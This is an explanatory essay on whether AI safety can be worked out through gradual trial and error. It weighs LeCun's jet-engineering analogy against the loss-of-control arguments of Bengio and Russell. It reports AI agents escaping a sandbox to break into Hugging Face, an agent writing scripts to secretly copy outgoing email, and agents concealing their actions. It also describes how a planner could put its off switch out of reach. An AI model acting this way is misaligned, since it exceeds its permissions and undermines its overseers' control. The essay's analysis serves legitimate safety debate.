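# Can AI safety be worked out step by step before AI systems act on their own?

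## What the claim says and the terms it uses

AI safety is the field of research and engineering that tries to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing harm through misuse, malfunction or unintended behaviour. Most of the systems now in dispute are large language models (LLMs), neural networks that developers train first to predict text and then to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Developers increasingly connect these models to browsers, code runners and email accounts, so a model's output can change files, send messages or spend money.

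Researchers disagree about how AI systems will become safe. Some expect engineers to make them safe the way they did other technologies, by building a system, seeing how it fails, correcting it and building again. This method is called iteration or gradual refinement. Others doubt that it will work for highly autonomous systems, which choose and carry out actions without a person approving each one. The best-known defender of the first view is Yann LeCun, a winner of the 2018 Turing Award and former chief AI scientist at Meta who now heads his own company, AMI Labs. Yoshua Bengio, also a Turing Award winner and co-chair of a United Nations scientific panel on AI, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, hold the second view.

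### The argument in four lines

Stripped down, the case for gradual refinement runs like this:

1. Dangerous autonomy does not exist yet.
2. It will come gradually.
3. Engineers can test and correct each step.
4. So safety can keep ahead of autonomy.

LeCun put forward a version of nearly all of this claim in Seoul on 12 October 2026. 박 (2026) reported his remarks for a Korean news site in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. LeCun said that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity, and that no superhuman system will suddenly appear because AI evolves gradually and in many fields at once. He also said that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, and that developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building a jet.

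The argument is older than present AI systems. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) collects many statements of it. The paper sorts the sceptics by type of mistaken thinking, but it quotes their own words. One passage, from a 2019 conversation with the AI researcher Rohin Shah, supports line 3: AI systems will probably fail in small ways before they fail in ways that could end humanity, and people will learn from the small failures, just as the discovery that AI systems were unfair led to a large body of research on fairness. The computer scientist Michael Littman went further in 2015. He thought engineers had to wait, because designing specific safety mechanisms for an AI that nobody yet understands was like engineering airbags before anyone had the idea of a car.

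Lines 1 to 3 could all be true and line 4 could still be false. "Gradually" describes the size of the steps, not how many happen in a year. According to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), the UN panel found that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle was doubling every four to seven months. A quantity that doubles steadily at that rate has no sudden jumps, yet it grows at least eightfold in under two years. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy likewise argue that a "soft" transition to very capable AI might take ten or twenty years, and the safety methods might take longer. Line 4 therefore needs a comparison between the speed of autonomy and the speed of correction, which the first three lines do not supply.

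### Three meanings of "science fiction"

People who call autonomous AI science fiction can mean quite different things by it, and LeCun has at various times meant more than one.

**Today's systems cannot act alone for long.** In The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026), LeCun points out that no robot can do what a ten-year-old can do without training, and that no car drives itself everywhere, though a teenager learns to drive in hours. He argues that language models do well on predictable sequences such as code and mathematics but do not reliably predict the results of actions in the physical world. A survey of definitions, *Defining AI Agents* (2026), describes fully autonomous agents as "not yet in operation", but it takes that statement from a 2025 work, and systems' abilities may have changed since then.

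**AI systems have no aims of their own.** This objection is to the vocabulary. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls talk of "rogue" agents an unhelpful anthropomorphism. Ramarao Kanneganti, the chief technology officer of a biotechnology software firm, makes a similar point, quoted in The New Indian Express. He says a machine need not develop evil intentions to cause trouble, because it "will follow our directions faithfully", and the trouble comes when it pursues them harder than its operator expected.

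The claim that **an AI takeover is fantasy** is a forecast about the worst outcome. LeCun told an interviewer that he has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Others base the same forecast on physical barriers. Mark Molyneux of the data-protection company Commvault, quoted in ITPro's *AI risk decoded*, says that an agent cannot simply decide to launch a nuclear weapon, because there are real obstacles between generating an instruction and carrying it out.

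LeCun tends to base the forecast on the claim about ability. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports that at Sciences Po in Paris in September 2026, he responded to warnings of an existential threat by saying that LLMs are very limited and not a viable path to human-like intelligence. This inference is incomplete, because another design might reach human-like intelligence even if LLMs can't. LeCun himself is building a different kind of system that he hopes will model the world and predict the consequences of actions.

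Evidence against one of these claims may not count against the others. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* reports that in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, and that no human directed the individual steps. This is evidence against the claim that today's systems cannot act alone, at least inside computers. It does not show that a takeover is likely, and the panel gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. The incident also doesn't settle the question of aims, because the panel describes the agents as pursuing a goal their developers never assigned, while Kanneganti would presumably say they pursued the assigned goal, a good score, by a route nobody had thought to forbid.

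Even if the critics of "rogue" are right that no system has aims in any deep sense, an agent could still act on its own and cause harm. Karthik Vaidhyanathan, a software engineering researcher at IIIT-Hyderabad, gives The New Indian Express the example of an agent told to cut the cost of a company's computers. If its permissions were loose, it might switch some of them off. The company would lose the use of those computers whether or not the agent had any intentions.

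### How a model becomes an agent

A model by itself turns text into more text. If asked about flights from Hyderabad to Bengaluru, it can list some, but the person still has to buy the ticket. An AI agent is a model run in a loop with tools, so that it takes many actions towards a goal. Vaidhyanathan illustrates the difference with flight booking, where an agent would work out the traveller's preferences, search for flights, compare them, select one and buy the ticket.

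Ordinary software, called a harness, surrounds the model and gives it memory, tools and repeated attempts. The harness passes the model the traveller's request and a list of functions it may call, such as "search flights" or "pay". The model produces a line of text in the format of a function call, with the cities and the date filled in. The harness recognises the format, runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. The model then produces another call, perhaps to check the baggage rules. This repeats until the model produces a call to "pay". A single line of code can determine whether the harness then sends the money or holds the call until the traveller clicks a button.

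Tool access means the permissions and connections that turn output into action, such as the browser, the card details and the email account that receives the ticket.

### Ability, permission and the tendency to exceed instructions

The booking example separates three things that the word "autonomy" tends to combine. Ability is whether the agent can complete the whole task without help. Permission is whether it holds the card details and may use them. The third is the agent's tendency to exceed its instructions, which shows when something goes wrong. Suppose the airline's form requires a passport number that the traveller never supplied. One agent stops and asks, while another searches the traveller's old emails until it finds a scan of the passport. Both may have the same ability and tool access but differ in their tendency to exceed instructions.

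In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue for separating the first two. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and treat it as a design decision. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while an agent that can only call a calculator has a great deal if it runs all day in the background with nobody watching. They propose five levels of autonomy, each named for the user's role. They illustrate the levels with a research report on the economics of generative AI, and the last column below applies them to the flight.

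| Level | The user is | What happens with the flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | an operator | The user searches and chooses; the agent summarises fares when asked |
| 2 | a collaborator | The agent drafts a plan; the user edits it, does some of the steps and can take over at any time |
| 3 | a consultant | The agent plans and searches, and asks about price, times and stopovers; the user can comment or pause it |
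| 4 | an approver | The agent picks the flight and stops only for a missing password or consent to pay |
| 5 | an observer | The agent books; the user can read the log and press an emergency off-switch |

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which uses these five levels to grade risk inside companies, traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea vehicles and to the levels of driving automation that regulators now use for cars. *Defining AI Agents* summarises a 2023 scheme by Morris and colleagues that ties higher levels of autonomy to progress in general ability, whereas some other scales treat autonomy as a free choice. The difference matters for line 4 of the argument, because people can withhold autonomy more easily if it is a setting they choose than if it is a by-product of progress.

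Feng and colleagues grade the autonomy that designers intend, so their levels don't measure an agent's tendency to exceed its instructions. They allow, for instance, that building a level 5 agent may be justified inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep a system's actions from reaching anything outside. The OpenAI agents were in a sandbox but still gained access they had not been permitted. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* notes that the agent had no legitimate basis for reaching the open internet, let alone Hugging Face's servers.

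Greater ability widens that gap. Kanneganti compares agents given the same instruction, to clean a house, and the same permission, to enter only by the front door. An older system stops when it finds the door locked, a more capable one looks for a spare key, and a still more capable one may try another way in. Rudaw quotes the UN panel's July 2026 report as finding "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". An agent that does follow instructions can also be unsafe, because the instructions may come from a thief. The consultant Dom Selvon warns in ITPro that companies give agents real credentials and then have them read emails and websites that anyone can write to.

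Bengio's account of the danger has nearly the same structure. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), he names a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot rely on being able to steer, constrain or shut down an autonomous AI system. Hindustan Times uses the phrase more loosely, for actions outside a system's intended rules, goals or oversight that operators find difficult to stop, steer or reverse, so a single brief incident can count. Russell says in the same article that significant loss-of-control events are already happening, which is different from claiming that humanity has lost control of AI.

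### What a time horizon measures

Researchers usually measure a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, made the measure standard. Testers collect tasks of many lengths, time skilled people on them, run the agent on each and fit a curve showing how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it gives 80%.

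How much shorter depends on the steepness of the curve. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/H)^k}$$

where *H* is the 50% horizon and *k* sets the steepness. Setting *P* to 0.8 gives a length of *H* divided by 4^(1/*k*). With *k* = 1, an invented value, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour, and succeeds 99 times in 100 only on tasks of about two and a half minutes. So two people can look at the same model and disagree about whether it "can work alone for hours", depending on how much failure they will put up with. A user who wants a cheap first draft may accept 50%. Nobody would accept it for bank transfers, though an attacker who needs to succeed only once might be quite content.

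The hours also refer to how long a task takes a person, so an agent may finish a four-hour task in ten minutes, or run all night on it and fail. The figure measures only the agent's ability, not what it is permitted to do or how it behaves when it is denied access to something.

### When trial and error works

Line 3 of the argument, that engineers can test and correct each step, carries most of the weight, and it is really several claims. Trial and error makes a technology safer when four conditions hold:

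1. The failure is survivable.
2. Somebody notices it.
3. Engineers understand its cause.
4. The correction arrives before a worse failure does.

This list was made to organize the dispute and does not come from either camp. Its items are familiar from the study of accidents in other industries.

Shah's expectation that small failures come first is a claim about the *survivable* condition. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) offered one reason for calm at the time, which was that the harm an AI could do was limited to the power people put directly in its control. That reason weakens once agents reach systems that nobody gave them. The same survey describes organisations that run hazardous technology for long periods without major accidents. They commonly have redundancy, train constantly in simulation and allow only limited trial-and-error learning. This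 suggests that people try not to rely on accidents for learning when an accident would be too harmful to accept.

Some faults are not *noticed* in any test. Early adaptive control systems would run steadily for a long time, suddenly oscillate and then settle again. Williams and Yampolskiy explain that designers could not predict this because it appeared only when the controller was running a real plant. In the Hugging Face case, Hindustan Times reports that the breach lasted from 11 to 13 July and that OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own side on 19 July.

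A fix aimed at the wrong cause may do nothing, or do harm. The UN panel's brief, quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, contrasts a system that errs through ignorance or confusion with one whose actions work together towards a goal its user does not share. More competence helps with the first problem but can worsen the second, because the system gets better at pursuing the bad objective. The two camps disagree most sharply about what caused the July incident. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LeCun blames leaky sandboxes. That problem has a known remedy. The UN panel agrees that OpenAI neglected basic security, but adds that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal their actions. Better sandboxes would at most partly solve that problem. Sometimes the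 developer does not know the cause either. In November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts, which it never ran, to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised recipient. The company suspected a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions, itself a safety measure, but said it was uncertain.

Whether a correction comes *in time* depends on how soon the next dangerous ability arrives. A correction that takes a year is soon enough if that ability is ten years off, but too late if it is six months off. The correction must also work on the next system, or engineers will have to start again with less time. The UN panel judges that safeguards are not keeping pace with capabilities. LeCun answers that capabilities are advancing more slowly than the panel supposes and will not go as far.

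## The engineering case for safety by gradual refinement

LeCun has argued for at least ten years that machines could take over only if their builders made repeated mistakes. In early 2016 he wrote on Facebook that a "Terminator style" takeover would require "many stupid engineering mistakes", ridiculously bad design and no regard for safety. He compared such a machine to a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no brakes and no way to turn it off. *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces the post. LeCun put any risk at least a few decades away.

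By June 2023 LeCun was using jets rather than cars as his analogy. He told reporters in Paris that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody had built one then, he argued, and engineers later made them extremely reliable. (Frank Whittle had filed a patent for a turbojet that January, but no turbojet aircraft flew until 1939.) *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) also quotes LeCun as saying that if developers realise a system is unsafe, "you just don't build it".

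TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview from the same year, contains the fullest version of the argument. LeCun said his opponents talk as if somebody in 1960 would build the first transatlantic jet, put a thousand people in it without testing it, and hope. He said nobody would do that, and that airliners became safe through decades of fine-tuning and careful engineering. He was still comparing AI with jets in Seoul in October 2026. 박 reported that he added there that, outside mathematics and software, today's AI only replays knowledge people have already accumulated.

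In its strongest form, the argument is that failures depend on the particular design, so engineers can't foresee many of them before the design exists. Someone writing safety rules in 1930 for the passenger aircraft of the 1950s would have covered propellers and piston engines, but not a pressurised cabin at 35,000 feet. The first versions of a design are weak and few, so their faults come to light while the stakes are low. By the time the machines are powerful, engineers have made many corrections. On this view, developers can follow the normal practice of testing small and then scaling up, without having to solve safety in advance.

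### Why LeCun thinks there is nothing to make safe yet

LeCun told TIME that researchers have not begun to solve the safety problem because they have no good design for a superintelligent system. He made the same point in 2024 in reply to a researcher who had left OpenAI calling for urgent work on controlling AI much smarter than people. LeCun wrote that somebody should first have the beginnings of a design for a system smarter than a house cat, according to a *Wall Street Journal* profile summarised in *Un pionier al Inteligenței Artificiale spune că AI rivalizează cu animalele*. A cat has a mental model of the physical world, a lasting memory and some ability to reason and plan, and he thought the leading AI models had none of these.

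LeCun explains his technical reasons most clearly in *Learning Abstractions*, a long published conversation with Google's James Manyika (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). He starts with prediction. A language model can give every possible next word a probability because the vocabulary is finite. Nobody can do that for every possible next frame of a video, so the method doesn't carry over from text to the physical world. He also sees a problem with planning, because a pure LLM produces one word after another without comparing alternatives. He grants that newer systems generate many candidate answers and have a second network pick the best, but he calls this a very primitive form of search. Nor does he think developers can fix these gaps by retraining. They can fine-tune a model on common questions, but there will always be many rarer ones that it answers with nonsense. In October 2025 he told a Seoul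 audience that LLMs would be obsolete within five years, according to 심, in *세계 4대 AI 석학의 충고… “LLM, 5년 내 구식 된다*.

Other researchers share part of this diagnosis. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) calls prediction and planning the "Achilles' heel" of AI agents, because current planners draw up a fixed sequence of actions and cope badly when other agents react. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise describes planning as brittle in changing environments, and also describes goal drift, in which an agent gradually departs from its objective over many interactions. This limit on ability is not reassuring, because an agent that loses track of its objective is also harder to direct.

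LeCun's account of LLMs casts doubt on his own view of their safety. If fine-tuning for good answers leaves a long tail of untrained cases, then fine-tuning for harmless answers, which he recommended in Seoul in October 2026, presumably does too. According to The Korea Times, he also asked that day how anyone could make sure that a system will act properly or safely, in the digital world or the physical one, if it can't predict the consequences of its actions. By that standard, today's LLM agents are not safe, though he thinks they are too limited to do anything terrible. For now, then, safety depends on their limitations and on well-built sandboxes.

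It therefore matters how long the weakness will last. LeCun expects machines to match humans in every domain eventually, but by stages. *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* (2026) describes his expected path as the intelligence of a rat, then of a dog, then of a human. He told Manyika that no ten people working in secret will get there in a few years, because the problem needs the whole scientific community. The trade publication Capacity reports another of his reasons, that AI researchers have a long history of predicting dates that were far too early. At Sciences Po in September 2026, according to Alliancy, he said only that superior intelligence would not arrive within the next three years. That is a minimum, and he may well think it will take much longer. Still, jets needed decades of fine tuning. If AI needs as long, and a superhuman system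 could arrive at any time after 2029, much of the fine tuning might come after the system does.

### How objective-driven AI would work

LeCun proposes building a machine in which safety is part of the procedure for choosing actions, rather than waiting for crashes. This plan is usually called objective-driven AI. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he left Meta to work on the world models it needs.

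An encoder turns camera images or other data into a compact description of the situation, called the state. A world model takes the state and a proposed action and predicts the next state. An objective scores how far a predicted state is from the one the user asked for. A planner then searches for the series of actions with the best predicted score, and guardrails exclude any series that leads through a forbidden state. In a simple form the planner solves

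$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}} C(s_T)\quad\text{subject to}\quad s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t)\ \text{ and }\ g_i(s_t)\le 0\ \text{ for every } i \text{ and } t$$

where *s* is the state, *a* an action, *f* the world model, *C* the distance from the goal and each *g* a guardrail, positive when the state breaks it.

Suppose a robot has to fetch a cup from a cluttered table while somebody sits beside it. One guardrail might forbid the arm from moving fast within half a metre of a person. The planner simulates thousands of movements in the world model, discards those in which the arm passes the person too quickly, and picks the best of the rest. The robot makes the first small movement, observes the scene again, and replans. An LLM told to be careful near people will usually comply because training made that likely, whereas the planner cannot select a movement that it predicts will break the rule. This is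 what LeCun meant when he told TIME that such a system "by construction" stays within its guardrails.

But the guarantee covers only predicted states, so if *f* is wrong, the planner can allow the arm to make a movement that hits someone. The encoder is another weak point. LeCun wants to train it with his joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a compressed representation of what comes next and leaves out unpredictable details. He compares this to the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure to its temperature without tracking individual molecules. This compression makes prediction possible, but a guardrail can only use information that the representation keeps. A toddler's sudden movements are hard to predict, so the representation may leave them out even though the guardrail must account for them.

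Someone then has to write the guardrails. LeCun told TIME that this is easier than people suppose, because it resembles making laws for people. The comparison is fair, but it's less reassuring than he intends, because legislators rarely get a law right the first time. They amend it after someone finds a loophole, and judges fill the gaps in the meantime. Guardrails would also improve by trial and error, so safety by construction would be only as reliable as their current version.

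### What researchers have built so far

Parts of the design already exist, such as Meta's V-JEPA 2, a world model with 1.2 billion parameters. According to *Meta, l'IA che prevede il mondo* (2026), it learned from more than a million hours of video, and then from about 62 hours of robot data that taught it how actions change a scene. The resulting controller ran robot arms in two laboratories where nobody had collected training data, and completed between 65% and 80% of pick-and-place tasks with unfamiliar objects. However, the laboratories were controlled settings, and the model's training data had included other robot arms at work.

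Progress since then has been quick. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) trains a single model both to propose actions and to predict their results. JEPA training can collapse, meaning that the encoder gives the same output for every input and prediction becomes trivially perfect. LeWAM guards against this by constraining the representations to a bell-shaped spread that is equal in all directions, which constant output could not satisfy. Its success rate was 89.7% on tasks with a lot of physical contact, compared with 28.6% for earlier JEPAs, and 46.2% on long tasks, compared with 10.9%. It also planned about 32 times faster. H-JEPA, a related design from October 2026 that LeCun helped create, stacks several such models. The top one predicts furthest ahead, and its predictions become subgoals for the one below.

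A model that fails at more than half of its long tasks is no threat to anybody, which supports LeCun's view of the timing. That failure rate is still far from a guarantee of safety. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* notes that real-world robots require guarantees that they will never take unsafe actions, and a success rate does not measure whether they will. For example, a robot could drop one cup in five without endangering anyone, or deliver every cup and knock someone over on the way.

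A guardrail can also miss danger if it relies on a world model that predicts only the average of the possible outcomes. HeadTopics' *Counterfactual World Models Enable Zero-Shot Physics Inference for Robots* describes new work by Balestriero, Kerda Varaku and LeCun on this weakness in earlier world models. In their example, a model predicts where a boat will land if it steers left across a river, but a hidden current carries it two metres further downstream. The new method adds those two metres to the prediction for steering right, so it works only after the first crossing has happened. Suppose instead that the current might carry the boat onto rocks on either side of a channel. The average of the two outcomes runs safely down the middle, so a guardrail that checked only the average would approve the trip.

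The design also assumes that people will keep supplying the objectives. LeCun told Manyika that humans will remain the boss even of systems that are better at research than they are, much as a professor directs doctoral students. He noted that the comparison is imperfect, since a doctorate is meant to make the student autonomous. Not everyone who works on world models wants people to keep setting the objectives. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) lists "autonomous objective formation" among the advances the field needs. Alliancy reported LeCun's dismissal of the danger from LLMs, but remarked that the world models he hopes to create seem to be the ones to worry about.

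### Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate?

LeCun's other support is about motives. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with him and Bengio, believes in LeCun's telling that a more intelligent entity will want to take over. LeCun thinks this is simply wrong. The desire to dominate, he told TIME, comes from evolution in social species with hierarchies. Orangutans are clever and largely solitary, and have no wish to dominate anybody. Nor are the cleverest humans usually the ones who want to lead. (Grown male orangutans do in fact fight each other over females, but he could pick a better animal without changing the point.)

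Luke Muehlhauser, a former executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, had answered this argument in 2016. He agreed with LeCun that the danger was probably decades away, but objected that he knew of no one who held the fear LeCun was rebutting, that of a malevolent machine. The concern was about convergent instrumental goals, the field's term for steps such as gaining resources or staying switched on, which help with almost any final goal and can hurt people incidentally.

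To explain the mechanism, he quoted Stuart Russell, who argued that when a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those other variables, the result may be very bad.

For example, a program divides 100 units of water between a factory and a river, and its objective counts only what the factory produces, so it gives the factory all 100. The operators add a guardrail that the river must get at least 30, and the program now gives it exactly 30. If the program can also pump groundwater, which the guardrail doesn't cover, it uses up the groundwater too.

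This applies especially to objective-driven AI, which is an optimiser with a list of constraints. Suppose a planner has the goal of sorting every parcel by six o'clock, and its world model is good enough to include the supervisor who switches the machines off at five. Among the plans it examines, those that put the off switch out of reach will score better than those that don't. The planner needs only a good prediction and a missing guardrail to choose such a plan, not a wish to dominate. A better world model lets the search find more of these plans.

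LeCun would presumably reply that engineers will include the off switch among the guardrails, and they surely will include anything so obvious. He is right that intelligence does not by itself produce a desire for power, but that does not refute Russell's argument. Whether the list of guardrails can ever be complete enough is an engineering question, and LeCun's answer is that engineers will find the omissions as they go.

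### The Comet

The history of his favourite comparison shows how engineers actually find omissions. The de Havilland Comet was the first jet airliner, and the British airline BOAC began flying passengers in it on 2 May 1952. In March 1953 one crashed on take-off at Karachi, killing 11 people. De Havilland reshaped the front edge of the wing. On 2 May 1953 another broke up in a thunderstorm near Calcutta, killing all 43 people on board. Investigators attributed the breakup to the storm.

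On 10 January 1954 a Comet airliner broke up in clear weather near Elba, killing 35 people. BOAC grounded its Comets. The wreck lay on the seabed, so engineers listed possible causes, including fire and engine failure, and made dozens of modifications to guard against them. The Comets went back into service on 23 March. Sixteen days later another broke up near Naples, killing 21 people. Britain withdrew the aircraft's certificate within the week.

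This time the investigators looked for the cause before they fixed anything. The Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough put a whole Comet cabin in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside to simulate flights. After the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, including its real ones, the cabin split from the corner of an opening in its skin. The Royal Navy raised much of the Elba wreck, which had cracked in a similar way near a window for an aerial. Repeated stretching had weakened the metal. The redesigned Comet 4, with a thicker skin and new windows, began carrying passengers in October 1958, four and a half years after the grounding.

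De Havilland had thoroughly tested a section of cabin, putting it through more than 15,000 pressure cycles, far more than the lost aircraft ever flew. But engineers had earlier pumped the same section to well above its working pressure to check its strength. This had toughened the metal around the corners, making the test section stronger than the cabin of any Comet in service.

Commercial flying has become much safer since then. Arnold Barnett of MIT and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. The risk fell by a factor of 39, roughly halving every decade.

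### How far AI resembles the jet

Beneath LeCun's words about decades of fine tuning, TIME's editors noted that the trial and error behind today's aviation safety "resulted in thousands of passenger deaths over the years". This doesn't refute him, since society accepted the deaths and hardly anyone now thinks it should have kept to ships. But it does mean that jets became safe partly through disasters, each limited to the people on board. Aviation history has no example of a first critical try, so it can't show whether the worst AI failure would be limited in the same way.

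De Havilland realised the Comet was unsafe only after it had built and sold the aircraft and several had been lost. LeCun's remark that developers who realise a system is unsafe just don't build it overlooks such late discoveries. Gradual refinement still worked for the Comet because Britain could ground the whole fleet and wait four years while older propeller aircraft carried the passengers. The first round of fixes had failed, and only the grounding stopped the deaths.

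Gradual refinement also worked for airliners because they changed slowly. An airliner today cruises at about the speed of the jets of 1958, so a lesson about metal fatigue in one aircraft model applied to the next, and halving the risk every ten years was fast enough. By contrast, the UN panel estimates that the complexity of tasks AI can handle doubles in months.

Some differences favour LeCun. Developers can run software through a million trials with no passengers aboard and can withdraw a bad version in an afternoon. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that at VivaTech, a Paris technology fair, he cited email as an example, saying engineers had fixed the spam and scams it brought. Scams still arrive every day, but filters did make email usable. He told TIME that Facebook's automatic detection of hate speech went from about 25% to 95% in five years. That is real progress, though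 the figure Facebook publishes is the share of *removed* posts that its software found before any user reported them, so it leaves out posts that neither the software nor a user caught.

Others in his camp compare AI to different industries. Lee Kwang-hyung, a former president of the Korean university KAIST, told the newspaper Seoul Shinmun that AI is a product like any other and has to pass safety checks before anyone can sell it. LeCun similarly wants governments to regulate uses such as medicine and transport under existing rules. Checks at the point of sale would not have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still evaluating them. Lim Jong-in, who chairs an AI committee at Soongsil University, prefers the comparison with nuclear power, where development continues under the strongest safeguards possible. Shin, in *AI doomsday fears are real, but panic isn’t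 the answer*, finds this the most rational course. It may be, but it differs from the method that made jets safe. Nuclear engineers have to satisfy a regulator on paper before they build, because nobody is willing to learn from meltdowns. Accepting the nuclear comparison therefore means rejecting the idea that safety can wait until the machine exists.

### A story or a forecast?

Some critics think all this takes the fear too seriously. Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI in 1979 and now teaches at Stanford, calls the idea that AI will come alive, resent its exploitation and wipe out humanity "complete and absolute nonsense". His interviewer, Claire Lehmann, attributes the fear to Bay Area communities that draw more on science fiction than on engineering. Russell's argument, however, does not depend on AI coming alive in this way. Lehmann (2026), in *AI Doomers Are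 Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, reports that Kaplan compares chatbots to a dog that can bark but can't bite, though he says agents are different.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the AI industry has imposed the story of dangerous AI on the public. He says it draws on a long history of tales about intelligent machines and on the myth of men so brilliant that only they understand the danger they have made. Ball thinks the proper reply is to address this framing, which disputes about probabilities miss. LeCun was harsher on 22 November 2026, when he accused Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of hyping dangers so that governments would outlaw open models and leave him in control. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026) also includes Amodei's statement that his company has never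 advocated such a ban.

These accounts may explain well why people believe AI is dangerous, but they are little help in judging whether it is. If someone raised on killer-robot films would fear AI whether or not it was dangerous, their fear is not evidence of either danger or safety. A listener should ignore it and look at the arguments. The same applies to financial interests. Amodei has something to gain from strict rules, and LeCun runs a company whose prospects depend on LLMs being a dead end.

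Fiction has a mixed record as a source of forecasts. H. G. Wells wrote about "atomic bombs" in 1914, and the physicist Leo Szilard read the novel before he conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, but nobody has built the time machine Wells also wrote about. LeCun himself came to AI partly through HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and this does not discredit his work on neural networks.

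Shin repeats a better version of the complaint from a *New York Times* article, which is that some of those who predict catastrophe believed in it long before AI was any good. If nothing since could have changed their minds, their confidence deserves little weight. But an early belief can also be a prediction that later events can test. Russell warned that a capable optimiser gives you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want", a line Muehlhauser quoted in 2016. LeCun described OpenAI's agents in similar terms in 2026, when he told Forlini they were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do".

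## The case that autonomy is something people grant and can withhold

LeCun's confidence depends heavily on the weakness of LLMs, so a much better LLM would undermine it. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor argue for calm without relying on that weakness. In *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they accept that AI abilities will probably keep growing indefinitely. They argue that ability alone does not put a system in charge of anything, because people decide what to connect it to. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed societies profoundly while people stayed in control.

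Many readers became more sympathetic to the essay after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them in August 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) thought these readers had misunderstood their essay. They wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that neither a poor release nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view. They expect the effects of AI to be slow even if the technology advances quickly.

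### Why use lags behind invention

The essay distinguishes three stages of technological change. Invention produces new methods, innovation turns them into products, and diffusion spreads those products through working life. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* slides for the World Bank illustrate the stages with LLMs, an AI code editor, and individuals making simple apps with that editor. Diffusion is usually the slowest stage because people have to change how they work. Electric power hardly showed in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. The gains came once factory owners had rebuilt their factories around production lines and reorganised the work.

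Diffusion is slower still where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 cases where decisions about people relied on software that predicts how they will behave or fare, such as criminal risk scores. Most of these programs still used decades-old statistical techniques. One newer tool, built by the medical software company Epic to predict sepsis, shows why caution is sensible. It did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and gave doctors a great many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests it was partly using diagnoses that doctors had already made.

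Learning by doing is also slower when mistakes can hurt people. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in hours because losing a game against itself harmed no one. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better driving allows more realistic trips, which supply better data. That loop took more than two decades because each expansion had to be safe enough to justify the next.

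If this pattern holds for agents, the authority people give them will grow far more slowly than their abilities, leaving time for corrections. This is the comparison of speeds that was missing from the four-line argument for gradual refinement.

### Ability and power

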